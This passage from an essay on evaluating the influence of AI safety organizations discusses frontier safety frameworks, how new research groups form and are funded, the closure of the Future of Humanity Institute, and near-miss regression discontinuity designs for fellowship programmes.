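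State laws also came late. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Such laws help explain why a company keeps a framework it might otherwise have abandoned. METR may also have influenced the laws, since Williams and Freund describe the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for them. Anthropic now meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document, so reading its Responsible Scaling Policy alone would miss part of what the laws changed.

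Companies also imitate one another. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". Five later frameworks, from Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, have both "Frontier" and "Framework" in their titles, as Google DeepMind's does. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". Its only evidence is the timing, and Google DeepMind's policy came eight months after Anthropic's. Williams and Freund also think many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

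Anthropic's claim and METR's are compatible, because METR could have influenced Anthropic, which could then have influenced the other companies. But an evaluator who credits each organization with all the later frameworks will count the same change twice. Contribution analysis, a method for judging an organization's part in a shared result, is one way to address this. METR's influence appears strongest on the first policy and on a few companies it helped directly. For most of the others, METR probably made the frameworks more specific and may have brought them about sooner, while the summit gave companies a reason to publish them.

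### The word, the procedure and the practice

The phrase "responsible scaling policy" hardly spread. Of the 12 documents, only Anthropic's has that title, so a keyword search for METR's term would miss 11 frameworks. Counting documents by type would overcount, because a company can publish a safety framework that leaves out the central idea.

The table matches the five components from 2023 with the nearest elements in METR's December 2025 comparison, which gives a closer look at what companies adopted.

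| Component proposed in 2023 | Nearest elements in the 2025 comparison | Frameworks out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Evaluation | Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| | Set times for testing | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
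| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements, while Cohere's has four. The elements that every company included, such as oversight and updates, would appear in almost any corporate risk policy, so they are weak evidence of METR's influence. METR's proposal was distinctive because it combined capability thresholds with conditions for halting development. Seven of the 12 frameworks have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so the number would now be six if no other company has changed its policy.

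METR chose the nine elements itself, and an organization that looks for its own categories in other people's documents is likely to find them. METR also counts stated intentions, however vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a much stricter standard to the same 12 companies. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so competitors had already promised much of what was missing.

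The two assessments differ most on accountability. METR found it in all 12 frameworks, but in the other assessment the median score for risk governance was 20%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for major decisions such as a pause, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. This matters more now that, under the California law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may also give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

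These scores do not measure METR's influence, because a framework could follow ARC Evals' outline faithfully and still score badly by the standards of nuclear safety. The scoring also requires judgement, and the scorers were not entirely independent of the companies, because they worked at SaferAI, which helped G42 with its framework.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practices may be better or worse than its documents suggest. Most of the evidence on practice comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. All three were using the procedure that ARC Evals had described, in which test results trigger stronger protections. They might have added some of those safeguards anyway,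 for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of what the policy changed inside a company. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like its policy. This required work from many teams with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal helped coordinate them. He is less sure that the policy improved security, because it may have drawn effort towards protecting model weights and away from more ordinary weaknesses. He helped develop the original idea and has a stake in its success, so his admissions of failure are more credible than his praise.

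Some changes to the policy made it easier to comply with. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that in an October 2024 review it found it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of its tests. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it made what it called a minor revision, excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. An evaluator who checked only whether the company met its standard would miss these changes.

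The largest change was the removal of the pause commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky's main defence is that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop on its own if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not crossed them. He also doubts that any leading company would stop for long because of a voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first and later came to a more favourable view, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

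Whether Anthropic abandoned METR's idea depends on which part of the original proposal is considered central. ARC Evals had asked whether a developer was prepared to pause. It had also suggested an exception for a developer that thought its competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had no other way left to prevent it. That developer could continue, but it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's current policy still includes testing and has expanded public reporting, but it no longer includes a binding promise to stop. An evaluation of METR's influence that ended in December 2025 would have found more of METR's proposal in force than one made a year later.

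### A named assessor and a common phrase

In other cases the developer states the outside organization's role, so evaluators don't have to infer it from dates and wording. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4, with a section on whether the model might have welfare that matters morally. It said that Eleos AI, an outside nonprofit that studies this question, had assessed the model, largely by interviewing it. The card is conclusive evidence that Eleos took part, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic took up the subject because of Eleos, since the company also ran its own welfare experiments for the section and might have published those alone. To find out, an evaluator would need to know who first suggested an assessment and whether Anthropic had already planned one.

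OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, presents the opposite difficulty. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including human agency. This is weak evidence of influence by an organization that had spent years urging developers to protect people's control over their own lives, because the phrase was already common. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission made "human agency and oversight" the first of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and philosophers had written about agency long before that. OpenAI also had its own reason to reorganize the document, since more capable models need to use judgement where instructions run out.

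The appearance of those two words is therefore at most weak evidence that any particular organization influenced OpenAI. An unusual definition that appeared in both OpenAI's policy and an earlier paper would be stronger evidence, as would a draft that changed after the organization commented on it.

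## New groups working on the same problem

A new team with no ties to METR is better evidence of a field than growth at METR. Suppose an engineering department in Brazil used money from Brazil's national research council to set up a team to test AI agents. The team's work would continue if METR closed or turned out to be using the wrong methods, whereas extra staff at METR would share its managers, methods and donors.

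A team that formed independently of METR is poor evidence that METR caused anything, because the team would have formed anyway. It may even count against a large effect. If the team began eighteen months after METR without having heard of it, then without METR this kind of testing would have started at most eighteen months later. The most useful groups for measuring an organization's influence on outsiders share no staff or donors with it but started because of its work.

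### Four ways a new group can start

GovAI is a spin-off of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance. The programme became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 to escape its bureaucracy. Staff lists from before and after such a move are enough to show that the new group is a spin-off. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened at Cambridge in 2012, is harder to classify because FHI's administrator became its first executive director, but it belonged to another university and set its own direction.

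Other groups share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended grants of $2,178,700 to Apollo Research, $1,557,000 to Timaeus and $660,000 to MATS. An evaluator needs the dates of a funder's first grants to a group to show that the funder seeded it, since a donor can also start supporting a group that is already running.

Some founders with no such ties say that an organization's work prompted them to start. The nearest example from FHI's history is its work on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software. FHI held a workshop on it in 2007 and published a roadmap the next year. Sandberg credits the roadmap with seeding a research community, but he co-wrote it. Better evidence would be a launch announcement or grant application in which the founders of a new laboratory named the roadmap as their reason for starting.

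Finally, a group can reach the problem independently. Bostrom wrote a paper in 1997 on when computers might be powerful enough for human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another early group concerned with superintelligent AI, was founded in 2000, so it cannot have introduced Bostrom to the subject. But groups seldom stay independent of each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

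| How the group started | Record that would show it | Evidence that interest spread | Evidence of the organization's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-off | Founders' job or fellowship histories | Weak | Strong |
| Same funder | Dated grants that paid for the launch | Weak | Weak, unless the organization advised the funder |
| Founders credit the organization | Launch announcement or grant application | Strong | Fairly strong |
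| Independently | Plans or papers from before any contact | Strong | None |

A group can fit several rows. Apollo and Timaeus, for example, are spin-offs of MATS, share a funder with it, and have founders who credit it. An evaluator should count each group once, in the highest row that applies, so that one close connection isn't counted as three separate pieces of evidence.

Founding dates can also mislead because groups change subject, so the relevant date is when a group took up the problem. FHI, for example, spent much of its first few years on the ethics of human enhancement and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

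### What the founders of Apollo and Timaeus say

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23. On MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page, he writes that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them get to know each other and follow each other's research without commitment. This is better evidence than the anonymous survey answer that made the same claim, because the source is named and describes a mechanism that others can check. Attendance lists would show how many of Apollo's founders were in that cohort, and any plan they had made before MATS to start the organization together would count against the claim.

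Even if the claim is true, it concerns only Apollo as an organization, and its founders might have studied deception in AI somewhere else without it. Hobbhahn was doing safety research before MATS. A grant record, also titled *Marius Hobbhahn*, shows a stipend of $30,103 awarded in July 2022 for nine months of independent research alongside a PhD. The record lists the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes. Two programmes therefore cite Apollo as a result of their support, and both could be right if Apollo needed support from each.

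MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme with Hobbhahn's statement and praise from Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus. Testimonials like these are a selected sample, since a programme has no reason to quote founders who say it made no difference.

MATS published the 2024 survey answer about the Timaeus agenda without a name, but it presumably came from Hoogland or a co-founder. It reads "we probably accelerated it by more than a year", and "we" may mean the founders. If so, the estimate describes how much Timaeus sped up its own research agenda, and MATS can claim only part of the credit.

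Other answers to the survey are harder to interpret. The founder of Cadenza Labs said that probably no version of that organization would have existed without MATS. The founder of PRISM Eval said that MATS had sped up its founding by more than six months, had made the outcome much better, and was possibly necessary for it to happen at all. Someone who organized two conferences on the mathematics behind Timaeus's agenda answered that they probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The answers may refer to different conferences, but because the form accepts all three, it can't be used to tell whether MATS made a project possible or only made it happen sooner.

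A programme adds much more research if an organization would not exist without it than if it only brought the founding forward. If a programme brought forward an organization of 8 people, the size of Timaeus, by a year, it added about 8 researcher-years, however long the organization lasts. If an organization of 19, the size of Apollo, would not exist without the programme, it has added 57 researcher-years after three years, and the total keeps rising. If two-thirds of those 19 people would have done similar work elsewhere, the three-year figure drops to 19.

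Claims of existence also become less believable as the period they cover gets longer. It is plausible that nobody else would have founded anything like Apollo by 2024, but much less plausible that nobody would have by 2030, given how fast the field was growing. Many claims of existence are probably claims of acceleration for which nobody has estimated how much sooner the group was founded.

### Whether existing groups encourage new ones

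Founders can describe what led to their own organization, but an organization may also make later foundings easier in ways that no founder notices. Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology, looks for such effects in whole populations of organizations. Its density-dependence model relates the rate at which new organizations appear to N, the number that already exist:

founding rate = exp(θ₁·N + θ₂·N²)

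Here θ₁ is positive, θ₂ is negative, and the result is a multiple of the rate when N is zero.

The positive term represents legitimacy. Carroll (1996) explains in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* that investors are wary of a new kind of organization, recruits are hard to find and customers don't understand what it does. Each new organization makes the type more familiar, until people take it for granted and further examples add little legitimacy. Existing organizations may also be the only places where future founders can learn the work.

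The negative term represents competition for money, staff and members. It depends on N² because the number of possible rivalries grows much faster than the number of organizations. Ten organizations form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

For example, let θ₁ = 0.04 and θ₂ = −0.0002. The founding rate peaks at N = −θ₁/(2θ₂), which is 100 organizations.

| Existing organizations | Founding rate, relative to N = 0 | Effect of one more organization on the rate |
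|---|---|---|
| 10 | exp(0.4 − 0.02) = 1.46 | +3.6% |
| 50 | exp(2 − 0.5) = 4.48 | +2.0% |
| 100 | exp(4 − 2) = 7.39 | about 0 |
| 150 | exp(6 − 4.5) = 4.48 | −2.0% |
| 200 | exp(8 − 8) = 1.00 | −3.9% |

If one organization a year would form when N is zero, the eleventh organization raises the rate from 1.46 to 1.52 a year, or roughly one extra founding every 19 years, not counting any that the extra organization encourages in turn. In this example, an early organization helps later ones form, but far less than its founders might hope.

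Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the idea on American labour unions from 1836 to 1985. They used a slightly different formula, N^α·exp(βN²), which also rises and then falls. They found histories for 633 unions but counted only 479 as foundings, excluding those that began as mergers or breakaway factions. The founding rate was highest when there were about 100 unions, at roughly twice the rate with 10. At the maximum of 211 unions, the rate had fallen to what it was with about 20. The pattern persisted when they allowed for immigration, economic conditions and changes in labour law.

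They also found that growth in industrial unions, which organized everyone at a workplace, reduced the founding of craft unions, which organized single occupations. Growth in craft unions did not reduce the founding of industrial unions. New groups working on one AI safety problem could similarly draw founders away from another.

Carroll reports that the great majority of tests in other industries supported the model. Support for its predictions about closures is more mixed. *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death* (Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes, 2004) reviewed 71 tests of whether organizations close less often as their numbers first grow, and more often later. Eight significantly contradicted the model, and about a dozen more failed to support it. A meta-analysis, *Organizational Form Emergence* (2014), found that density increased legitimacy on average,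 but that the effect varied greatly between populations and was stronger where an organization's goals seemed simple and its products were tangible. Few outsiders would describe AI safety research that way, so growth in the number of organizations may increase its legitimacy less.

### Too few organizations to fit the curve

The 2025 headcount lists fewer than 70 technical safety organizations, which is too few for the model. Excluding one duplicate, 9 were founded in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. If organizations appeared at random at a constant average of 12 a year, the typical deviation from that average would be about √12, or 3.5, so these figures are consistent with no change in the rate. They are equally consistent with a modest legitimacy effect as the number of organizations already on the list tripled, from 16 at the start of 2021 to 49 at the start of 2024. There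 is even less data for a single problem, since the list's evaluations category contains only METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Researchers also cannot estimate the competition term until a population has become crowded enough for foundings to decline. AI safety may not have reached that stage. Very few of the listed organizations had closed, so N rose almost every year, along with funding, public interest and the abilities of AI models. A regression could not separate the effect of N from those of the other factors.

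The list also leaves out many organizations that failed early. Carroll and a colleague found 2,149 American car manufacturers, and more than 3,000 attempts to start one that never produced a car. A list of AI safety organizations compiled from websites in 2025 will miss most groups that broke up in 2019. Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes consider the most widely accepted explanation for tests that contradict the model to be that their data lack the early years, without which it is almost impossible to separate the effects of legitimacy from those of competition.

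Even a good fit would provide little information about a particular organization. METR and a two-person start-up each add one to N, so they have the same influence in the model.

### How much of the money comes from one funder

In the 2026 count of conference papers, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy. The next most credited philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. A survey of funders lists about $554 million in AI safety giving for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million, or 72%. Many of the survey's figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because Coefficient also funds other grantmakers.

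One way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share and add the results. For 2025 the sum is about 0.54. Its inverse, 1.9, is the number of equally large funders that would give the same concentration. Philanthropy for AI safety was therefore slightly more concentrated than if two donors had each given half. The survey does not cover what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

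When one funder is this large, a shared donor is weak evidence that two groups are connected. If 20 new groups each got one funder at random, with odds proportional to these amounts, about 14 would have Coefficient's money. But those 14 would not be evidence that interest had spread to new donors, and a change of strategy at Coefficient could threaten all of them. An evaluator can report how many new groups paid for their launch entirely with money from outside the founding community. The Brazilian team would count, and so would a university group launched with a grant from an ordinary research council.

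The organization may also have influenced the funder. Sandberg writes that FHI's ideas on existential risk and long-term strategy shaped effective altruism. If FHI persuaded the movement's donors that AI was dangerous, a group those donors later funded may have received its money partly because of FHI, even if its founders never read FHI's work. To trace this influence, an evaluator would need the funder's own reasons for choosing the topic.

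Funding may become less concentrated. The same survey forecasts that Coefficient will give about $1 billion in 2026, or 56% of a total of nearly $1.8 billion. It also forecasts $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. A group funded by the foundation would be independent of Coefficient, but the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models the group might have to criticize.

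### What happened to FHI's research after it closed

An organization's closure tests whether the field it promoted can continue without it. The Hewlett Foundation's planned exit from cyber policy raises the same question about a funder. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough quotes the closing statement, in which FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI is a fairly good test case because it did not close for lack of interest in its subjects. It also had money. Open Philanthropy had granted it £13.3 million in 2018, and much of that remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring.

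| Research area | Where it continued | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | GovAI, and think tanks in several countries | Mostly philanthropic donors |
| Technical AI safety | AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities | Companies, governments and philanthropic donors |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Eleos AI and other groups | Philanthropic donors |
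| Automation and jobs | Another programme at the Oxford Martin School | The school, while the work was at FHI |
| Risk models in insurance | A collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking | Amlin, a reinsurance company, while the work was at FHI |
| What a spacefaring civilization could achieve | Mostly an unpublished book by Sandberg | No successor funder named |

AI governance work continued on a larger scale. GovAI had 40 people in the 2025 headcount, about as many as all of FHI had at its peak. But GovAI had left Oxford three years before FHI closed, so its survival shows that a spin-off can outlast its parent, but is little evidence of whether outsiders had taken up the subject. Continued work on digital minds is similarly weak evidence, because Robert Long, who led FHI's programme on the subject, went on to co-found Eleos AI.

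Technical AI safety is the best evidence of interest beyond the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI wrote in its closing statement that leading AI companies, government agencies and academic centres now pursued topics that had once struggled to survive in a single philosophy department. Companies and governments have their own budgets, and most of their safety researchers never worked at FHI. However, they also had their own reasons to hire safety researchers once AI models became powerful, so the fact that this work continues does not show that FHI started it.

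Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, concedes that it was often not the only early group on a topic. He writes that many of its outside associates "contributed the lion's share of field building". He sees FHI partly as a stable base where researchers in new fields could meet.

The closure was also too gradual for a simple before-and-after comparison. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and lead researchers left over the following years. Staff turnover had always been high, since FHI offered to renew the contracts of only about 30% of the people it hired. An evaluator would do better to start in 2019, before the freeze, and track each research area's staff and funding, separating former FHI employees from everyone else. If the number of people who had never worked at FHI kept growing in an area, that area no longer depended on FHI, whether or not FHI had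 created it.

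## Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed

A training programme accepts some applicants and rejects others in every round, so it allows repeated comparisons, whereas an organization closes only once. The rejected applicants wanted the same careers but didn't get the help, so what they do next suggests what the accepted applicants would have done without the programme. The fairest comparison is with applicants who scored just below the cutoff.

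In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, ERA and AI Safety Camp, and looked for comparisons between accepted applicants and those who narrowly missed. The auditor, who was new to AI safety, used AI tools to find and extract what each programme had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
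|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on their participants' opinions. But according to the auditor, all 17 programmes score applicants numerically, keep their contact details and reject most of them, so they already have much of what they need to compare accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed.

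The audit covers only what programmes made public. Some of the highest placement rates were the hardest for readers to check. LASR Labs gave its 90% rate only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gave its 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. The auditor also thought that the richest programmes shared the least detail. AI Safety Camp had published Arb's assessment in full despite its small budget, while BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, had not defined the "impactful roles" that it said a quarter of its graduates reach. A MATS staff member replied that the camp probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money. That would explain why a poorer programme published more, but the lack of evidence from richer ones is still a problem.

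The same person doubted that independent evaluators would do better than grantmakers, who know the research well. Critics answered that understanding AI safety and measuring a programme's effect are different skills. Both are partly right, because judging the quality of a fellow's research takes expertise in the field, but an evaluator without that expertise could still find out whether rejected applicants also got safety jobs.

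### How a cutoff creates a comparison

Comparing everyone a programme accepted with everyone it rejected would mostly show that it picked strong applicants. A regression discontinuity design separates the effect of the programme from the effect of being a stronger applicant:

1. Take each applicant's score and the cutoff for admission.
2. Record the same outcome for everyone near the cutoff, such as whether they work in AI safety 18 months after the decision.
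3. Fit one line relating score to outcome below the cutoff, and another above it.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff. The gap between them is the estimated effect.

As an equation, with *distance* standing for the score minus the cutoff:

outcome = a + γ × accepted + b₁ × distance (if rejected) + b₂ × distance (if accepted)

Here *accepted* is 1 or 0, and γ is the jump at the cutoff. In an invented example, the programme admits people who score at least 70.

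| Score | Accepted | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 20% |
| 60 | No | 30% |
| Just under 70 | No | 40% |
| Just over 70 | Yes | 60% |
| 80 | Yes | 70% |
| 90 | Yes | 80% |

If applicants are spread evenly over these scores, 70% of those accepted and 30% of those rejected end up in the field. Half of that 40-point difference is the programme's effect. The other half is a selection effect, because applicants with higher scores are more likely to end up in the field whether or not they are accepted.

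The design assumes that, without the programme, outcomes would change smoothly across the cutoff. People with scores of 69 and 71 should differ only slightly in ability and motivation. The assumption fails if staff who know the cutoff raise their favourites' scores to get them over it. Evaluators can look for signs of this, such as unusually many scores just above the cutoff or a sudden jump there in applicants' earlier publications.

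Selection in AI safety seems noisy enough to make it plausible that applicants just above and just below the cutoff are similar. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts' applications, compared information from the application forms with mentors' later ratings. In the three cohorts with reported figures, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. A difference of one or two points near the cutoff is therefore a weak predictor of who will do better.

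### Running it on past applicants

A programme can make this comparison without changing its admissions process. It needs its old scores and decisions, and it can look up most outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety after 18 months as the main outcome and publications as a second. For a programme that mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, the time until someone's first safety job would be more informative. If accepted applicants are ahead after one year but those who narrowly missed have caught up after three, the programme sped up entry into the field.

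Applicants gave their information so that the programme could decide whether to accept them, not for research. The auditor therefore recommended either asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal case for using their data without it. The auditor also recommended replacing names with codes and reporting nothing about individuals. Future application forms could include a consent box.

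Whoever runs the study should publish the outcome definitions and planned analysis, with a timestamp, before seeing any results. Otherwise a programme could run the comparison privately and release it only if the results were favourable. The person who decides which jobs count as AI safety should also not know which applicants were accepted. Alumni often list the fellowship on their profiles, so someone else would have to remove those mentions first.

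Choosing the cutoff can be hard when selection happens in several stages. For MATS's summer 2026 round, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of 2,203 applicants reached mentor review. Mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

In the largest track, a score based on a language model's grading largely decided who reached the mentors. *MATS fellow selection* reports that mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants who got through. Applicants just above the cutoff therefore had almost no more chance of a fellowship than those just below it, so comparing them would reveal nothing about the fellowship's effect. The cutoff was also not strict, because some people reached the mentors by other routes, which *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes. Among applicants in that track who did reach the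 mentors, the score predicted only moderately well whom they would rank. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68% of the time. The better cutoff for a study of MATS is therefore the one between an offer and the waiting list in each mentor's own ranking.

Near-misses may also get in later. About 26% of applicants in that round had applied to MATS before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and others will have joined a different fellowship. The evaluator should leave everyone in the group where the first decision put them, and then adjust:

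effect of taking part = gap in outcomes / gap in participation

Suppose 95% of accepted applicants take part, and 25% of near-misses later join the same programme or a similar one. If the two groups' employment rates differ by 14 points, the effect of taking part is 14 / (0.95 − 0.25), or 20 points. Dropping the near-misses who got in later would be a mistake, because they are probably among the most able and determined.

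### What near-miss studies of science funding found

Research funders also score applicants and fund those above a cutoff, and researchers have tracked applicants on both sides of it. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. It compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out.

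| Later outcome | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed, not counting the first grant. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ in this way, which suggests that the first grant caused the gap. Winning advanced people's careers, but Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications or citations.

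Part of the narrow winners' advantage came from persistence. Near-misses won a mid-career grant in 25% of cases when they applied (10/40), and narrow winners in 44% (26/59). If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded only 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a second grant. By this rough calculation, their greater willingness to apply explains about 5 of the 16 points. A fellowship's rejections may likewise discourage some promising people from trying again, which would widen the gap between the two groups even if the fellowship taught its participants nothing.

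Earlier research suggested that rejection could also help applicants. A study of American biomedical scientists who applied to the National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005 compared 623 who narrowly missed funding with 561 who narrowly won it. Narrowly missing raised the chance of disappearing from the agency's system by about 12.6 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the papers published over the next five years by scientists who had narrowly missed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for those who had narrowly won.

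A team at the Research on Research Institute then tested both findings on more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Help 'near miss' researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025). Most of these programmes had no strict cutoff, so the team estimated one for each competition and compared the five funded and five unfunded applicants closest to it, 1,699 people in all. Twenty percent of the funded group won a later grant, compared with 18% of the unfunded group. This gap is much smaller than the Dutch one, and the team attributed it mainly to funded people applying more often.

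The team also found that near-misses who reapplied had published papers in the meantime that were cited 6.35 times as often as the average for their field, compared with 3.90 times for narrow winners. The difference disappeared when the team included people who had not reapplied, probably because unsuccessful applicants tend to try again only if their research is going well. The American researchers had tried to correct for this by removing some of the weakest narrow winners, but the team's simulation showed that such a correction can be inadequate. An evaluation of an AI safety fellowship would have the same problem if it compared the work only of people who were still in the field. The near-misses would look impressive, and the evaluators might conclude that the fellowship had held people back.

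A reader pointed out to Times Higher Education that the study covered only applications to the same funder. An applicant who narrowly missed but won money elsewhere would appear to have given up. Following people across all employers avoids this problem.

When review scores are incomplete, researchers must use weaker methods. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) analysed 814 finalists for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council, 408 of them successful. Because many scores were missing, the researchers weighted the unsuccessful finalists to resemble the successful ones in age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded characteristics. They did not need the applicants' consent, because the funder's terms allowed this use of its records.

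Winners went on to receive more research income a year, by 0.6 standard deviations, but did not publish more or attract more citations overall. Women who won were cited more than women who did not, by about 0.26 standard deviations, and men showed no significant effect. (The two estimates for citations per year do not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that women benefit more is weaker than it looks.)

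Weighting cannot correct for anything missing from the records, such as how convincing the board found a finalist. Stavropoulou and Viney also removed 45 unsuccessful finalists who had won a similar award from another funder. This left a comparison group without such awards, but it removed some of the strongest people from that group only, which probably made the awards look more valuable than they were.

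### How many applicants it takes

Suppose a fellowship raises the share of people working in AI safety from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a plain comparison of two groups needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

That is about 95 people per group. A discontinuity design needs more because it estimates the heights of two sloping lines at their ends, where a fitted line is less certain than in its middle. If scores are evenly spread, it needs about four times as many.

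Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *Getting off to a flying start?*, studied a Dutch grant that pays new PhDs to do research abroad for up to two years. They had 75 small competitions, each with its own committee scores. To combine them, they gave the lowest-ranked winner in each competition rank 0, the next winner up rank 1, the best unsuccessful applicant rank −1, and so on. They dropped one competition because they had data only on its winners. Their main analysis used the 873 people ranked from −4 to 3.

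In that group, 14% of the unsuccessful applicants and 6% of the winners stopped publishing within five years. This 8-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it looks statistically reliable. The discontinuity estimate was 5.7 points with a standard error of 4.3, and adjusting for gender, discipline and earlier work reduced it to 0.8 points. To match the precision of the plain comparison, the discontinuity design would need about (4.3/1.9)², or five, times as many people.

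| True rates | Plain comparison | Discontinuity design, at five times the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 per group | 475 per group |
| 55% and 45% | 390 per group | 1,950 per group |

Non and colleagues found that the grant had no significant effect on leaving academia, publications, citations or the number of co-authors. But the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on leaving academia only if that effect was at least about 12 percentage points (2.8 × the standard error of 4.3), and just 14% of unsuccessful applicants stopped publishing altogether. The grant would have had to keep nearly all of those people in research for the study to detect the effect reliably. A similar result for an AI safety fellowship would not show that the fellowship failed. To show that, an evaluator should name the smallest effect worth paying for and test whether the data rule it out.

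AI safety cohorts are small. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, ARENA about 30, and MATS now takes about 120. A simple comparison of MATS's 126 offers in summer 2026 with its 63 waitlisted applicants would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting a rise in an outcome from 40% to 60%, but it would not separate the fellowship's effect from the effect of being ranked higher. With a discontinuity design, the chance of detecting that rise drops to about 20%. Collecting 475 waitlisted applicants would take eight rounds of that size.

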